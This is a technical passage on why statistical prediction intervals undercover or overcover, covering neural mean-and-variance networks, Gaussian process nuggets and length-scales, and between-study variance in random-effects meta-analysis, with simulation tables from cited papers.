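Coverage falls as the network gets wider, most of all where data are scarce. When Bai and colleagues froze the larger network's inner layers at their random starting values and trained only the last layer, coverage returned to between 88% and 90%. To check whether misspecification explained the linear model's undercoverage, they also replaced the real outcomes in one dataset with outcomes simulated from a fitted linear model. The undercoverage at high κ was much the same.

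In the extreme case, the fit passes through every training point, so the residuals are all zero and the 90% limit is the same as the predicted centre. Bai and colleagues show that for symmetric noise, coverage is then close to 50% whatever the nominal level.

Searching for the narrowest interval directly has the same weakness. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Prediction Intervals for Regression*, study methods that minimise the average interval width while keeping, say, 95% of the training observations inside. These methods tend to pick intervals that fit the training noise, so true coverage can easily be below 95%. They raise the training target by a margin, which must grow with the flexibility of the model and shrink as n grows. They set this margin with separate data. Too large a margin makes the intervals needlessly wide.

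### The Gaussian loss has no lower limit

Many neural networks output a noise variance as well as a prediction, so that intervals can be wider where the data are noisier. Nix and Weigend introduced the design in 1994. Training minimises the Gaussian loss, which is the negative logarithm of the normal density apart from a constant:

L = ½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

Here μ(x) is the predicted mean, σ²(x) is the predicted variance, and the total loss is the sum over the training observations. The first term penalises a large variance, and the second penalises a variance that is too small for the residual.

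For a residual of size e, the variance that minimises the loss is e², which gives a loss of log e + ½. The loss is −1.8 for a residual of 0.1, −4.1 for 0.01 and −6.4 for 0.001, and each further tenfold cut lowers it by another 2.3, without limit. If the network fits even one training point exactly and its predicted variance there goes to zero, the total loss goes to minus infinity, however badly the network predicts the other points. If the variance is fixed at σ², the loss at a point cannot fall below ½ log σ², so a perfect fit lowers the loss only by removing the residual.

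Fitting every training point exactly is the extreme form of the shrinking residuals in least squares. Training lowers the loss in many small steps by following its gradient. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, point out that once the residual is zero, the gradient only pushes the variance down, and it pushes harder as the variance shrinks. They also warn that preventing the exact fit may reduce accuracy, because the predictions of very large networks on new data often keep improving after the network has fitted every training point.

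### Small predicted variances distort the mean

Estimating the variance along with the mean can worsen the predictions as well as the intervals. In the Gaussian loss, the size of the gradient with respect to an observation's predicted mean is its residual divided by its predicted variance. Suppose two observations have residuals of 0.1 and 1, and matching predicted variances of 0.01 and 1. Under ordinary squared error, the gradient for the badly fitted observation is ten times as large. Under the Gaussian loss, the gradient is 10 for the well-fitted observation and 1 for the badly fitted one. Training then improves the fit further where it is already good, which shrinks the variance there again and gives the poorly fitted region even less weight.

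Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, demonstrate this on a sine curve with amplitude 0.4 and a noise standard deviation of 0.01. A network trained on squared error fit the curve in 100,000 updates. A network trained with the Gaussian loss had still not fit it after ten million, and predicted a nearly flat line with a large variance over part of the curve. The weight on observations in that region had fallen to about a hundredth of its value under equal weighting. The intervals there may contain the data, but they are far too wide because the predicted variance includes the network's error.

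Their remedy multiplies each observation's loss by its predicted variance raised to a power β, and treats that factor as a constant when computing the gradient. With β = 0 this is the Gaussian loss, and with β = 1 the mean trains exactly as under squared error. They recommend β = 0.5. On a benchmark that predicts the heating needs of buildings, it cut the root-mean-square error (RMSE) from 2.25 to 1.12, compared with 0.92 for squared error alone. On a benchmark that predicts the drag of yachts, it raised the RMSE from 1.22 to 2.35, so the method does not always help with small datasets.

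Researchers disagree about how common this distortion is. Jordahn and colleagues trained several kinds of mean-and-variance network until the predictions stopped improving on held-out data, and found that the Gaussian loss gave about the same accuracy as its modified versions. They suspect that other researchers stopped training when the held-out likelihood was best, which can happen long before the mean has converged.

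### Fixing the variance early and regularising it separately

Nix and Weigend originally advised starting with a warm-up, in which the variance stays fixed and only the mean trains, so that every observation counts equally until the mean is reasonable. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023), in *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks*, show why this matters with a small example. One group of observations scatters around 2 and another, less noisy group scatters around 5, and the model fits a single mean for both groups but a separate variance for each. The Gaussian loss then has two minima, one with the mean near 2 and one near 5, and the starting point determines which one training reaches. With the same fixed variance for both groups, the loss has a single minimum, at 3.5 if the groups are of equal size.

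They also tested regularising the mean and the variance separately. Regularisation adds a penalty on large weights, which makes the fitted function smoother. Most software applies one penalty strength to the whole network, but noise usually varies more smoothly than the mean, so the variance should usually have the stronger penalty. They chose the strengths by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model on part of the data and scores it on the rest. The best penalty for the variance was similar to the one for the mean or about ten times stronger, and never weaker.

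The next table gives their results on the building and yacht benchmarks, where the differences were largest. The log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the predicted density at observations left out of the fit, and higher is better.

| Training | Buildings: RMSE | Buildings: log-likelihood | Yachts: RMSE | Yachts: log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither remedy | 2.20 | −1.25 | 8.87 | −0.60 |
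| Variance fixed at first | 0.85 | −1.18 | 1.00 | −0.25 |
| Separate regularisation | 0.47 | −0.69 | 3.31 | −0.48 |
| Both | 0.51 | −0.74 | 0.92 | −0.22 |

On the building data, holding the variance fixed during an initial warm-up cut the error by more than half but barely changed the likelihood, which suggests that the variances were still poor. Separate regularisation improved both. On the yacht data, the warm-up mattered more than separate regularisation. Neither made a clear difference on Boston house prices. Across the seven benchmarks, separate regularisation never did significantly worse than a shared penalty.

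These experiments measure accuracy and likelihood, not how often the intervals would contain new observations. A warm-up also doesn't prevent the variance from collapsing later, because the variance is free to change again once the warm-up ends. In the paper's sine example, the warm-up corrected the fit of the mean, but the variance still appeared slightly overfitted.

### Estimating the variance on held-out data

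Estimating the variance from held-out observations avoids the collapse, because the network has not fitted them and so has not shrunk their residuals. The simplest method keeps the trained network and multiplies all its predicted variances by one constant, chosen to maximize the likelihood of the held-out data. For normal distributions, that constant is the average of the squared held-out errors, each divided by its predicted variance.

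Jordahn and colleagues tried this on a collection of molecular properties, people's ages in photographs, and two tabular datasets. For the energy of a molecule's highest occupied orbital, rescaling reduced the Gaussian loss on test data from 281 to −1.94. A loss of 281 means that the root-mean-square error was more than 20 times the predicted standard deviation. For age, the loss fell from 27.4 to 3.37. For California house prices, it fell only from 0.68 to 0.55, probably because training had stopped before the network could fit every point. Before rescaling, the networks often correctly assigned larger variances to worse predictions, but the overall scale was wrong.

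In a second version they kept the mean network unchanged and used the held-out data to fit a new variance function for each inner layer, linear in that layer's values. They then averaged the resulting distributions. This gave a better likelihood than rescaling on most targets, and for one molecular property it did so with only 200 held-out observations, about 0.2% of the training set.

The reported coverage is an average over 13 prediction targets. Interval widths are relative to those of split conformal prediction, which sets the width by ranking errors on held-out data.

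| Network, with variance scaled or fitted on held-out data | Coverage at nominal 80% | At nominal 95% | At nominal 99% | Average width at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One constant variance | 85.8% | 90.6% | 92.5% | 1.36 |
| Gaussian loss | 89.3% | 95.8% | 98.0% | 1.38 |
| β-weighted loss | 88.5% | 95.7% | 98.0% | 1.12 |
| New variance functions, one per layer, averaged | 88.6% | 96.8% | 98.8% | 1.33 |
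| New variance function, all layers together | 81.7% | 93.2% | 96.9% | 0.87 |

The networks trained on the Gaussian and β-weighted losses give 80% intervals that cover too often and 99% intervals that cover too rarely. A single scale factor can match the average squared error, but rescaling a normal distribution doesn't give it the heavier tails that the errors have. The constant-variance intervals are on average a third wider than the conformal ones and still cover less. For each target, both methods use the same centre and one width for all inputs, so the constant-variance intervals must be too wide on some targets and much too narrow on others.

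*Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* proposes another design, in which the variance does not affect how the mean is trained. Jordahn and colleagues found in their tests that its predictions were as accurate as those of a network trained on squared error, but that its nominal 95% intervals had 89.5% coverage after rescaling. They suggest that the inner layers of a network trained only for the mean may discard information about the noise.

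Held-out errors include both the noise and the error in the model's prediction. In the least squares example at κ = 0.5, the squared held-out errors average 2σ², so an interval that uses this variance has 95% coverage without a separate term for parameter uncertainty. The same interval with the exact noise variance, obtained from replicate measurements, would have 83% coverage. But reporting the held-out variance as the instrument's noise variance would overstate it by a factor of two.

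Holding out 200 of the 1,000 observations leaves 800 to fit 500 parameters, which raises κ to 0.625 and the error variance from 2σ² to about 2.7σ². The interval has the right coverage but is 15% wider than one from a model fitted to all 1,000.

### Interval methods compared at a nominal 90%

Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021), in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, compared most of these approaches on ten datasets of 135 to 52,397 observations. They split each dataset at random into training and test data 50 times and constructed 90% intervals with every method. All the neural networks had one hidden layer of 64 units.

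Before calibration, coverage varied widely between datasets, with some intervals too narrow and others too wide. Methods built on an explicit probability model came closest to 90%, including mean-and-variance networks and deep ensembles, which train several such networks from different random starts and pool their outputs.

A plain dropout ensemble in effect fixes the noise variance at zero. Its interval comes from the spread of 50 predictions, each made with random parts of the network switched off, and that spread reflects only uncertainty about the network's weights. Dewolf and colleagues found that the method could not reach the required coverage, even approximately. In least squares, an interval with only the parameter term has a width ratio of √κ, so a nominal 95% interval has 62% coverage at κ = 0.2. Coverage would be lowest for a well-determined model, where almost all of the prediction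 error is noise.

Adding the predicted noise variance restored coverage, but on two very skewed datasets, about Facebook posts and blog comments, the mean-and-variance networks and deep ensembles produced intervals about a hundred times wider than those of other methods. The Gaussian loss depends on squared errors, so a few extreme values can greatly inflate the variance. Removing data points above a threshold made the intervals much narrower.

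Dewolf and colleagues then set aside half of the training data to recalibrate every method with conformal prediction, which brought coverage close to 90% for all of them. Methods that were already well calibrated tended to produce wider intervals after recalibration, since the model had trained on only half of the data. Using a quarter of the data for calibration instead of half reduced the average width by 7% and left coverage about the same. When they calibrated on the same observations used for training, coverage dropped sharply for some models, because the training residuals understated future errors, as they do in least squares.

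The κ table shows that a correct noise variance cannot make up for leaving parameter uncertainty out of the interval, and two recent papers on deep networks add that uncertainty. *Calibration Prediction Interval for Non-parametric Regression and Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the usual undercoverage to ignored variability in the fitted function, and corrects the estimated distribution of the outcome for that variability. Under several technical conditions, the corrected network intervals have at least nominal coverage even in finite samples. *Prediction Inference of Time Series with Standard ReLU Deep Neural Networks* (2026) deals with sequences in which each value depends on earlier ones. Its basic interval reaches nominal coverage as the sample grows but undercovers in small samples. A second interval also simulates the gap between the fitted function and the true one, and needs fewer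 observations to reach the same coverage. That interval still draws its noise from the network's training residuals, so it relies on the network not having fitted much of the noise.

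## Gaussian processes with a fitted noise term

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before any data arrive, it gives some curves, usually smooth ones, a higher probability than others. Readings then make curves that pass far from them improbable, and the spread of the curves that are still probable measures the uncertainty about f(x). The interval therefore allows for error in the fitted function, unlike the interval from a plain mean-and-variance network. Geostatisticians have used the method, which they call kriging, since the 1960s to map quantities between measured places. Engineers use it as a fast substitute for slow computer simulations.

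For any set of inputs, the function's values have a joint normal distribution. A formula called the kernel sets the covariance of each pair of values. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = a² exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

The amplitude a is the standard deviation of the function around its mean, which is zero here. The length-scale ℓ controls how quickly the function changes. Values one length-scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, and values three length-scales apart 0.01. Each reading also contains noise with variance σ², known in kriging as the nugget.

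Let K be the matrix of kernel values between the n measured inputs, and k* the column of kernel values between those inputs and a new input x. The readings y then have covariance matrix M = K + σ²I, where I is the identity matrix. The prediction and the variance of its error for a new reading at x are

f̂(x) = k*ᵀM⁻¹y

s²(x) = a² + σ² − k*ᵀM⁻¹k*

Without any data, the predictive variance s²(x) is a² + σ². The last term subtracts the part of the variance of f(x) that the readings explain. The 95% predictive interval is f̂(x) ± 1.96 s(x). If the kernel and its parameters are right, the interval's coverage is exactly 95%, averaged over functions and noise. The readings y do not appear in the formula for s², so they affect the width only through the fitted parameters, and an error in those parameters directly affects the interval.

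Most software chooses a, ℓ and σ² by maximum likelihood. The log-likelihood is

−½ yᵀM⁻¹y − ½ log|M| − (n/2) log 2π

The first term is low when the readings are improbable under the chosen parameters. The second penalises parameters that spread probability over many different sets of readings, which limits how wiggly the fitted function is.

### Two explanations of six readings

Suppose an analyst takes readings at x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and gets −0.7, −1.0, −0.1, 0.8, 0.4 and 1.2. The readings rise overall but dip at x = 1 and x = 4. Either the function dips there or the dips are noise. The table compares one setting for each explanation, both with amplitude 1.

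| | Wiggly function, little noise | Smooth function, much noise |
|---|---|---|
| Length-scale | 1 | 5 |
| Noise standard deviation | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Log-likelihood | −6.4 | −6.6 |
| Prediction at x = 2.5 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 95% interval for a new reading at x = 2.5 | 0.24 to 0.86 | −0.97 to 1.17 |

The readings are only 1.2 times as probable under the wiggly setting as under the smooth one, yet the wiggly setting's interval is less than a third as wide. If the smooth setting is the true one, the wiggly setting's interval contains 32% of new readings at x = 2.5. If the wiggly setting is true, the smooth setting's interval contains practically all of them.

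In a wide gap the order reverses, and the wiggly setting gives the wider interval. Halfway across a gap of four units, with readings two and three units away on either side, the wiggly setting gives ±1.9, almost as wide as with no data. The smooth setting gives ±1.2, because its function can't change much over four units.

Maximum likelihood picks one setting and discards the other. If these two were the only candidates and equally plausible beforehand, the likelihoods would give them probabilities of 55% and 45%. Averaging their predictive distributions with these weights gives a 95% interval from −0.77 to 0.99. Under this average, the plug-in interval, 0.24 to 0.86, would contain a new reading with probability 66%.

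Fixing the noise variance can determine which length-scale the fit chooses, rightly or wrongly. With the noise standard deviation fixed at 0.1, the log-likelihood of the smooth setting falls from −6.6 to about −30, because a smooth curve can't pass that close to all six readings. The fit then chooses a short length-scale, and if the true noise is 0.5, the interval at x = 2.5 is far too narrow. With the noise fixed at 0.5, the log-likelihood is −6.9 at length-scale 1 and −6.6 at length-scale 5, so the two fit the readings almost equally well. The choice matters less here, because every interval extends at least 0.98 on each side of the prediction.

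Repeating a measurement at one of the existing inputs would distinguish the two settings better than measuring at a new one, because the difference between two readings at the same x doesn't depend on the function. That difference has a standard deviation of 0.14 under the first setting and 0.71 under the second.

### Why plug-in intervals are too narrow

Zimmerman and Cressie analysed the problem in 1992. Rivera (2026), in *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification*, sets out their argument. Let f̃ be the best prediction with the true parameters and f̂ the prediction with estimated ones. For normal data the error variance splits into two parts:

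E(f − f̂)² = E(f − f̃)² + E(f̃ − f̂)²

The plug-in formula leaves out the error that comes from estimating the parameters. It also puts the estimates into the formula for the prediction variance with known parameters, which gives a value that is too low on average. The shortfall is largest when the sample is small, the correlation between readings is weak or the kernel has the wrong smoothness. Zimmerman and Cressie suggested that the plug-in interval has close to nominal coverage if the correlation is at least moderate and the sample is not too small.

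Muré (2017), in *Optimal Compromise Between Incompatible Conditional Probability Distributions*, measured the shortfall in coverage by simulation. Each simulated function had three inputs, and the model was fitted to its exact values at 30 random points in a cube. The model used a Matérn kernel with the smoothness parameter set to its true value and one length-scale estimated per input. The amplitude was also unknown, but averaging over its posterior gave a t distribution, as for repeated readings. The table covers five combinations of true length-scales, each with 500 simulated functions and 100 test points per function.

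| Length-scales used in the interval | Coverage at nominal 95% | Average width, compared with true parameters |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 95% | – |
| Maximum likelihood | 88–90% | 6–8% narrower |
| Posterior mode | 90–92% | 2–6% narrower |
| Average over the full posterior | 94–95% | 8–16% wider |

The posterior mode is the most probable set of length-scales given the data and a prior. It gives slightly better coverage than maximum likelihood, but it is still one set of values treated as exact. Averaging over the posterior recovers almost all of the lost coverage.

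These models have no noise, and the nugget is fixed at its true value of zero, but the plug-in interval still misses about twice as many values as it should. By the coverage formula, an interval 6–8% too narrow would cover about 93%, so narrowness explains only part of the shortfall. The rest arises because wrong length-scales also shift the centre of the interval, and because the width is much too small in some samples and too large in others.

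Coverage for a single function can also differ from 95% even when every parameter is correct. Neighbouring values of a smooth function are correlated, so if the interval misses at one point, it will probably miss nearby too. Muré's 95% is an average over many functions, and a test on one function gives less information about coverage than the same number of independent test points would.

Coverage also depends on which inputs are measured. Muré used 100 exact values of the Ackley function, a standard test function, with ten inputs, to predict 1,000 others. With random inputs, the maximum likelihood intervals covered 87% and the full posterior intervals 91%. With inputs spread out so that no two were close together, coverage fell to 74% and 80%. Spreading the inputs helps fill gaps, but without close pairs it is hard to estimate the length-scale, which describes how quickly the function changes.

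A follow-up paper, *A Comprehensive Bayesian Treatment of the Universal Kriging model* (Muré, 2018), treats the function's mean as unknown. An unknown constant mean made almost no difference to coverage. An unknown linear trend lowered it by a point or two, to 87–89% for maximum likelihood and 92–94% for the full posterior. When the true function had a trend but the model assumed a mean of zero, coverage was only 77–82% for maximum likelihood and 88–91% for the full posterior. The full posterior averages over length-scales, which accounts for uncertainty about them but cannot correct a wrong trend.

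### The nugget for a program without noise

A deterministic computer program always returns the same output for the same input, so its noise variance is zero. Acharki, Bertoncello and Garnier (2021), in *Robust Prediction Interval estimation for Gaussian Processes by Cross-Validation method*, tested whether a Gaussian process for such a program should also have a nugget of zero. They evaluated the logarithm of a ten-input function with two sharp peaks at 600 random points and held out a quarter for testing.

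They fitted the model in two ways, by maximum likelihood and by leave-one-out cross-validation, which chooses the parameters with the smallest average squared error on the omitted values. The nominal level was 90%.

| Nugget | Fitting method | Coverage | Average width | Coverage after recalibration | Width after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | Maximum likelihood | 92.7% | 0.46 | 90.0% | 0.44 |
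| Fixed at 0 | Cross-validated squared error | 45.3% | 0.15 | 88.0% | 0.43 |
| Estimated, 0.017 | Maximum likelihood | 99.3% | 0.65 | 92.0% | 0.23 |
| Estimated, 0.017 | Cross-validated squared error | 100% | 1.19 | 85.3% | 0.23 |

With the nugget at zero, maximum likelihood gave good coverage and cross-validation gave terrible coverage, although both predicted equally accurately. Cross-validation covered poorly because it greatly underestimated the amplitude. When the nugget is zero, the amplitude cancels out of the prediction f̂, so the squared prediction error does not depend on it, but the amplitude still sets the width of the interval. The cross-validated intervals were about a third as wide as the recalibrated ones, and for that width ratio the coverage formula gives 42% at a nominal 90%.

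Estimating the nugget moved coverage in the other direction. The program had no noise, but the model estimated some, and the intervals became so wide that they covered nearly all the test points. After recalibration, however, the intervals from the model with a nugget were only about half as wide as those from the model without one. Acharki and colleagues conclude that including a nugget is better. But their comparison does not isolate the nugget's effect, because the model without a nugget used a kernel for rough functions and the model with one used a smoother kernel. With 150 test points, chance alone also moves measured coverage by two or three percentage points.

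Gramacy and Lee argued in 2012 that a nugget can help even when the program has no noise. Patil, Gramacy and colleagues (2026), in *Vecchia approximated Bayesian heteroskedastic Gaussian processes*, repeat the advice, noting that a nugget close to zero is possible for a deterministic program but that estimating a larger one is sometimes better. A kernel that is too smooth cannot reproduce fine detail in the function. Rivera notes that the fitted nugget then absorbs this short-range structure and overstates the measurement noise. This is useful for an interval because the detail that the kernel misses is part of the prediction error, whether or not it is noise.

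### When a fixed nugget lowers coverage

A nugget of zero forces the fitted function through every reading, noise included. The interval at an input already measured then has zero width, so a repeat reading with any noise falls outside it. Between close neighbours the interval is usually too narrow, as in the six-reading example with the noise fixed at 0.1. Far from any reading it can be too wide, because fitting the noise has made the length-scale short. Average coverage over all inputs can therefore be higher than coverage near the data.

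For a noise-free program, the true noise variance is zero, and coverage with the variance fixed at zero depends on the rest of the model. In Acharki and colleagues' test, a model with a zero nugget and a rough kernel, fitted by maximum likelihood, covered slightly more than 90%. The risk of undercoverage is greater when the kernel is smoother than the function, because nothing in the model then accounts for the detail the kernel misses.

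The same problem affects a nugget fixed from replicate measurements, because replicates at one input measure only the noise. Suppose the noise variance is 0.01 and the kernel misses detail with variance 0.03. Near existing readings, where the rest of the function is well determined, the prediction error has variance 0.04 but the interval uses 0.01. A 95% interval is then half as wide as it should be and covers only 67%, even though the noise variance is right. A fitted nugget would move towards 0.04 and restore most of the coverage.

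This explains why Gaussian processes with an estimated nugget often cover too much, unlike most models with an estimated noise variance. Acharki and colleagues also tested a smooth function with a little noise, where nominal 90% intervals covered 94% after maximum likelihood and 98% after cross-validation. When they predicted the first year's production of about 1,850 gas wells in the Utica shale in the north-eastern United States, nominal 80% intervals covered 92.8% of held-out wells. On a third function, which suited the kernel, nominal 90% intervals covered 91.3% after maximum likelihood.

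Overcoverage does not guarantee that intervals are safe in small samples. In the six-reading example, the likelihood is slightly higher for the setting with little noise. Either the nugget or a short length-scale can account for the same scatter, and telling them apart requires replicates or closely spaced inputs.

### Noise that varies with the input

A single nugget gives every input the same noise variance. Suppose the noise standard deviation is 0.5 at half of the inputs and 1.5 at the other half, and that noise makes up nearly all of the prediction error. The best single variance is the average, 1.25, which gives a standard deviation of 1.12. A nominal 95% interval then covers 93% of new readings overall, but practically 100% at the quiet inputs and 86% at the noisy ones.

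A heteroskedastic Gaussian process models the logarithm of the noise variance with a second Gaussian process, so the variance stays positive and changes smoothly with the input. Goldberg and colleagues proposed this design in 1998, but it required too much computation for more than a few hundred readings. Later versions reduced the computation by fitting one best value for each noise variance instead of averaging over a posterior. Patil and colleagues object that treating those values as exact understates the uncertainty. Their method samples whole noise curves from the posterior. On a small motorcycle-accident dataset, most of the sampled variances were larger than the single most probable ones, and the intervals were generally wider.

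They then applied the method to simulated water temperatures in a Virginia reservoir. Each simulation used one of 31 weather forecasts, so every combination of date, depth and forecast horizon had 31 replicates. The spread between replicates usually grew with the horizon, especially near the surface. The dataset had about nine million simulated temperatures. They held out a fifth of the combinations for testing.

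An earlier method, by Holthuijzen and colleagues, fitted one Gaussian process to the averages of the replicates and a separate one to their scatter. Its 90% intervals covered less than 90% of the held-out values, and far fewer than the new method's intervals did, even though they were wider on average. The extra width was in the wrong places, and on some dates and depths the earlier method was substantially wrong about both the centre and the spread.

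The new method's coverage also depended on a deliberately high noise variance. At each input, Patil and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the variance's posterior instead of its average. If the logarithm of the variance has a posterior standard deviation of 0.3, this raises the noise standard deviation by 28%. With the average, their intervals were too narrow. Even with 31 replicates per input and a posterior for the noise, an unbiased variance was not enough, for the same reason as with repeated readings.

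### What the corrections recover

In 2003, Wang and Wall proposed two bootstrap corrections to the plug-in variance, and Sjöstedt-de Luna and Young used the bootstrap to adjust the interval's limits instead. These methods address uncertainty about the parameters, as does Muré's full posterior average. Rivera says the variance corrections improve on the plug-in in small samples, but they assume normal data and the right kernel. If the kernel is wrong, the bootstrap simulates functions with the same wrong smoothness, so it cannot reveal the error.

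More data make this limitation worse in relative terms. A Gaussian process prediction is a weighted sum of the readings, and a wrong kernel gives wrong weights. Rivera proves that as n readings fill a fixed region more densely, the error from estimating the parameters of a suitable kernel shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the extra error from using a kernel in the wrong smoothness class approaches a positive constant. The proof assumes some measurement noise and at most three inputs.

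The effect of assuming the wrong smoothness can depend on the direction of the error. An overly rough kernel did no harm in Muré's follow-up study, where some of the true functions were smoother than the model assumed. Maximum likelihood with the right trend had 89% coverage there, compared with 87% when the smoothness was right, and the intervals were shorter.

Cross-validation uses real prediction errors, so it can detect a wrong kernel. Acharki and colleagues' recalibration treats the two limits of the interval separately. For the upper limit of a 90% interval, it multiplies all the length-scales by a common factor and resets the amplitude until 95% of the training values fall below their leave-one-out limits. Of the settings that achieve this, it takes the one closest to the original fit. In the table, recalibration nearly tripled the width of the intervals that covered 45% and cut the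 width of those that covered 99% by almost two thirds. Test coverage after recalibration ranged from 85% to 92% on the noise-free function.

Recalibration is also much faster than averaging over the full posterior. On that function with no nugget, maximum likelihood took 10 seconds, recalibration brought the total to two and a half minutes, and averaging over the full posterior took almost five hours. The full posterior's coverage was 92.9% without a nugget and 99.6% with one, nearly the same as maximum likelihood's. With 450 training values, the posterior was so concentrated that averaging over it changed little. Muré's models had only 30 values, and averaging corrected most of their undercoverage. Posterior averaging is therefore most useful when data are scarce and the model is right, while cross-validation is the better choice if there are plenty of data but the model is doubtful.

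Rivera's own estimator uses cross-validation to correct the plug-in variance. It subtracts the noise variance from each squared cross-validation error and divides the result by the plug-in variance. This ratio should be near 1 if the kernel is right and well above 1 if its smoothness is wrong. Single ratios are very erratic, so the method limits extreme values and smooths the ratios across the inputs. It then multiplies the plug-in variance at a new input by the smoothed ratio, so the correction can be larger where the model fits worse.

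To estimate the noise that this method subtracts, Rivera takes half the average squared difference between readings at each of the two shortest separations and extends the line through those two values back to a separation of zero. Rivera does not use the fitted nugget because it would be too large if it had absorbed fine detail. For the six readings above, the two values are 0.251 and 0.501, which give a noise estimate of almost exactly zero. That would favour the wiggly function, but six readings are far too few for a reliable estimate.

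In Rivera's simulations the estimator generally did better than four alternatives, and its advantage grew with the error in the assumed smoothness. When the kernel was right, the estimator could overcorrect and make the intervals too wide. It estimates the error in predicting the noise-free value f(x), so an interval for a new reading still needs an added noise variance, which the estimator does not supply.

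## Separating real variation from measurement noise: meta-analysis and weak sensors

Results from several trials of one drug vary because each trial measures the drug's effect with some noise, and because the effect itself differs from one group of patients to the next. A hospital that wants to know how the drug will work for its own patients needs an interval for the true effect there, whose width should reflect only the real differences. Analysts can't observe these differences directly, so they estimate their variance by subtracting the noise variance from the total variance of the results. This estimate is often poor, even when the noise variance is exactly right.

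### Variance by subtraction

In the standard random-effects model, the result Y_k of study k is the study's true effect plus noise with variance σ_k². The true effects follow a normal distribution with mean μ and between-study variance τ², so the total variance of Y_k is σ_k² + τ².

If all K studies have the same noise variance σ², the estimate of τ² is s² − σ², where s² is the sample variance of the results. For normal data, s² has a standard deviation of (σ² + τ²)√(2/(K − 1)), and so does the estimate, because σ² is a constant. With ten studies, this standard deviation is 0.94τ² if τ² equals σ², and 5.2τ² if τ² is a tenth of σ².

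DerSimonian and Laird extended the subtraction to unequal noise variances in 1986. *Methods to estimate the between‐study variance and its uncertainty in meta‐analysis* describes theirs as possibly the most frequently used estimator and the default in many programs. Each study gets a weight w_k = 1/σ_k², and the weighted squared deviations from the weighted average Ȳ add up to Cochran's Q:

Q = Σ w_k (Y_k − Ȳ)²

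If the true effects are all equal, Q averages K − 1. Otherwise its average is

K − 1 + (S₁ − S₂/S₁)τ²

where S₁ is the sum of the weights and S₂ the sum of their squares. Setting this average equal to the observed Q and solving for τ² gives the estimator:

τ̂² = max(0, (Q − (K − 1)) / (S₁ − S₂/S₁))

Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, apply the DerSimonian–Laird estimator to 14 studies that compare how well people with eating disorders and healthy controls switch between tasks. Q is 16.73, which exceeds K − 1 by 3.73, and dividing that excess by the denominator of about 167 gives a τ̂² of 0.022. If the true effect were the same in every study, Q would have a standard deviation of about 5.1, so noise alone could easily produce an excess of 3.73.

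Noise can also push Q below K − 1, which makes the variance estimate negative. The formula then replaces it with zero. When the noise variances are equal and known exactly, the probability of this follows from the chi-squared distribution.

| True τ² ÷ noise variance | 3 studies | 5 studies | 10 studies | 30 studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 54% | 48% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 38% | 26% | 9% |
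| 1 | 39% | 26% | 12% | 1% |
| 10 | 9% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

An estimate of exactly zero is therefore weak evidence that the true effects are equal. Time series models can also produce variance estimates of zero.

### The standard prediction interval

If τ² were known, the gap between the true effect in a new study and the estimated mean μ̂ would be normal with variance τ² + SE², where SE is the standard error of μ̂. Higgins and colleagues put the estimate into this formula and replaced the normal quantile with one from the t distribution:

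μ̂ ± t √(τ̂² + SE²), with K − 2 degrees of freedom

This became the standard interval in meta-analysis software, where it is usually called the Higgins–Thompson–Spiegelhalter interval. Higgins and colleagues call the choice of K − 2 a compromise. Other statisticians had suggested K − 1 or K − 4 for similar problems, and K − 2 works with as few as three studies.

The t quantile is exact for repeated readings of one quantity but only approximate here, because the analyst subtracts a constant and replaces negative values with zero. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls it an ad hoc modification.

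For the 14 studies, the mean difference is 0.36 and the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.74. Higgins and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis with a flat prior on τ, which gave an interval of −0.12 to 0.84 and a 95% range for τ² of 0.00002 to 0.2. A different vague prior gave an interval of −0.008 to 0.73, so the choice of prior still affected the interval with 14 studies.

When the between-trial variance τ² is estimated as zero, the standard prediction formula only widens the confidence interval for the mean. *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* includes six trials of vitamin K antagonists for preventing strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. The estimate of τ² is 0.000, but its 95% confidence interval reaches 0.667. The mean odds ratio is 0.37, with a confidence interval of 0.27 to 0.51. The standard prediction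 interval is 0.24 to 0.59, which is 42% wider than the confidence interval on the logarithmic scale. If τ² were 0.667, 95% of true odds ratios would fall between one fifth of the typical value and five times that value.

### Coverage in simulations

Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta‐analysis*, simulated 10,000 meta-analyses for each combination of number of studies and between-study variance, τ². They estimated τ² by restricted maximum likelihood, a version of maximum likelihood that accounts for the mean also being estimated. The table gives the coverage of the standard 95% interval for studies of equal size.

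| True τ² ÷ noise variance | 3 studies | 5 studies | 7 studies | 10 studies | 100 studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.6% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 92.8% | 89.0% | 88.3% | 94.9% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 95.0% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 94.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 93.9% | 91.5% |

With three studies, the t multiplier is 12.7 and the interval covers almost everything. Coverage then falls as the number of studies grows, whereas with repeated readings it rises as the number of readings grows.

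Much of this fall comes from samples where τ̂² is zero. Suppose τ² equals the noise variance but τ̂² is zero. With five studies, the interval still covers 77% of new true effects, because the mean is uncertain and the t multiplier is 3.2. With ten studies, the mean is less uncertain and the multiplier is smaller, so the interval covers only 49%. In the earlier table, τ̂² is zero in 12% of ten-study samples. If the intervals from the other 88% covered 95%, average coverage would be 89%, close to the 88.3% in the simulation.

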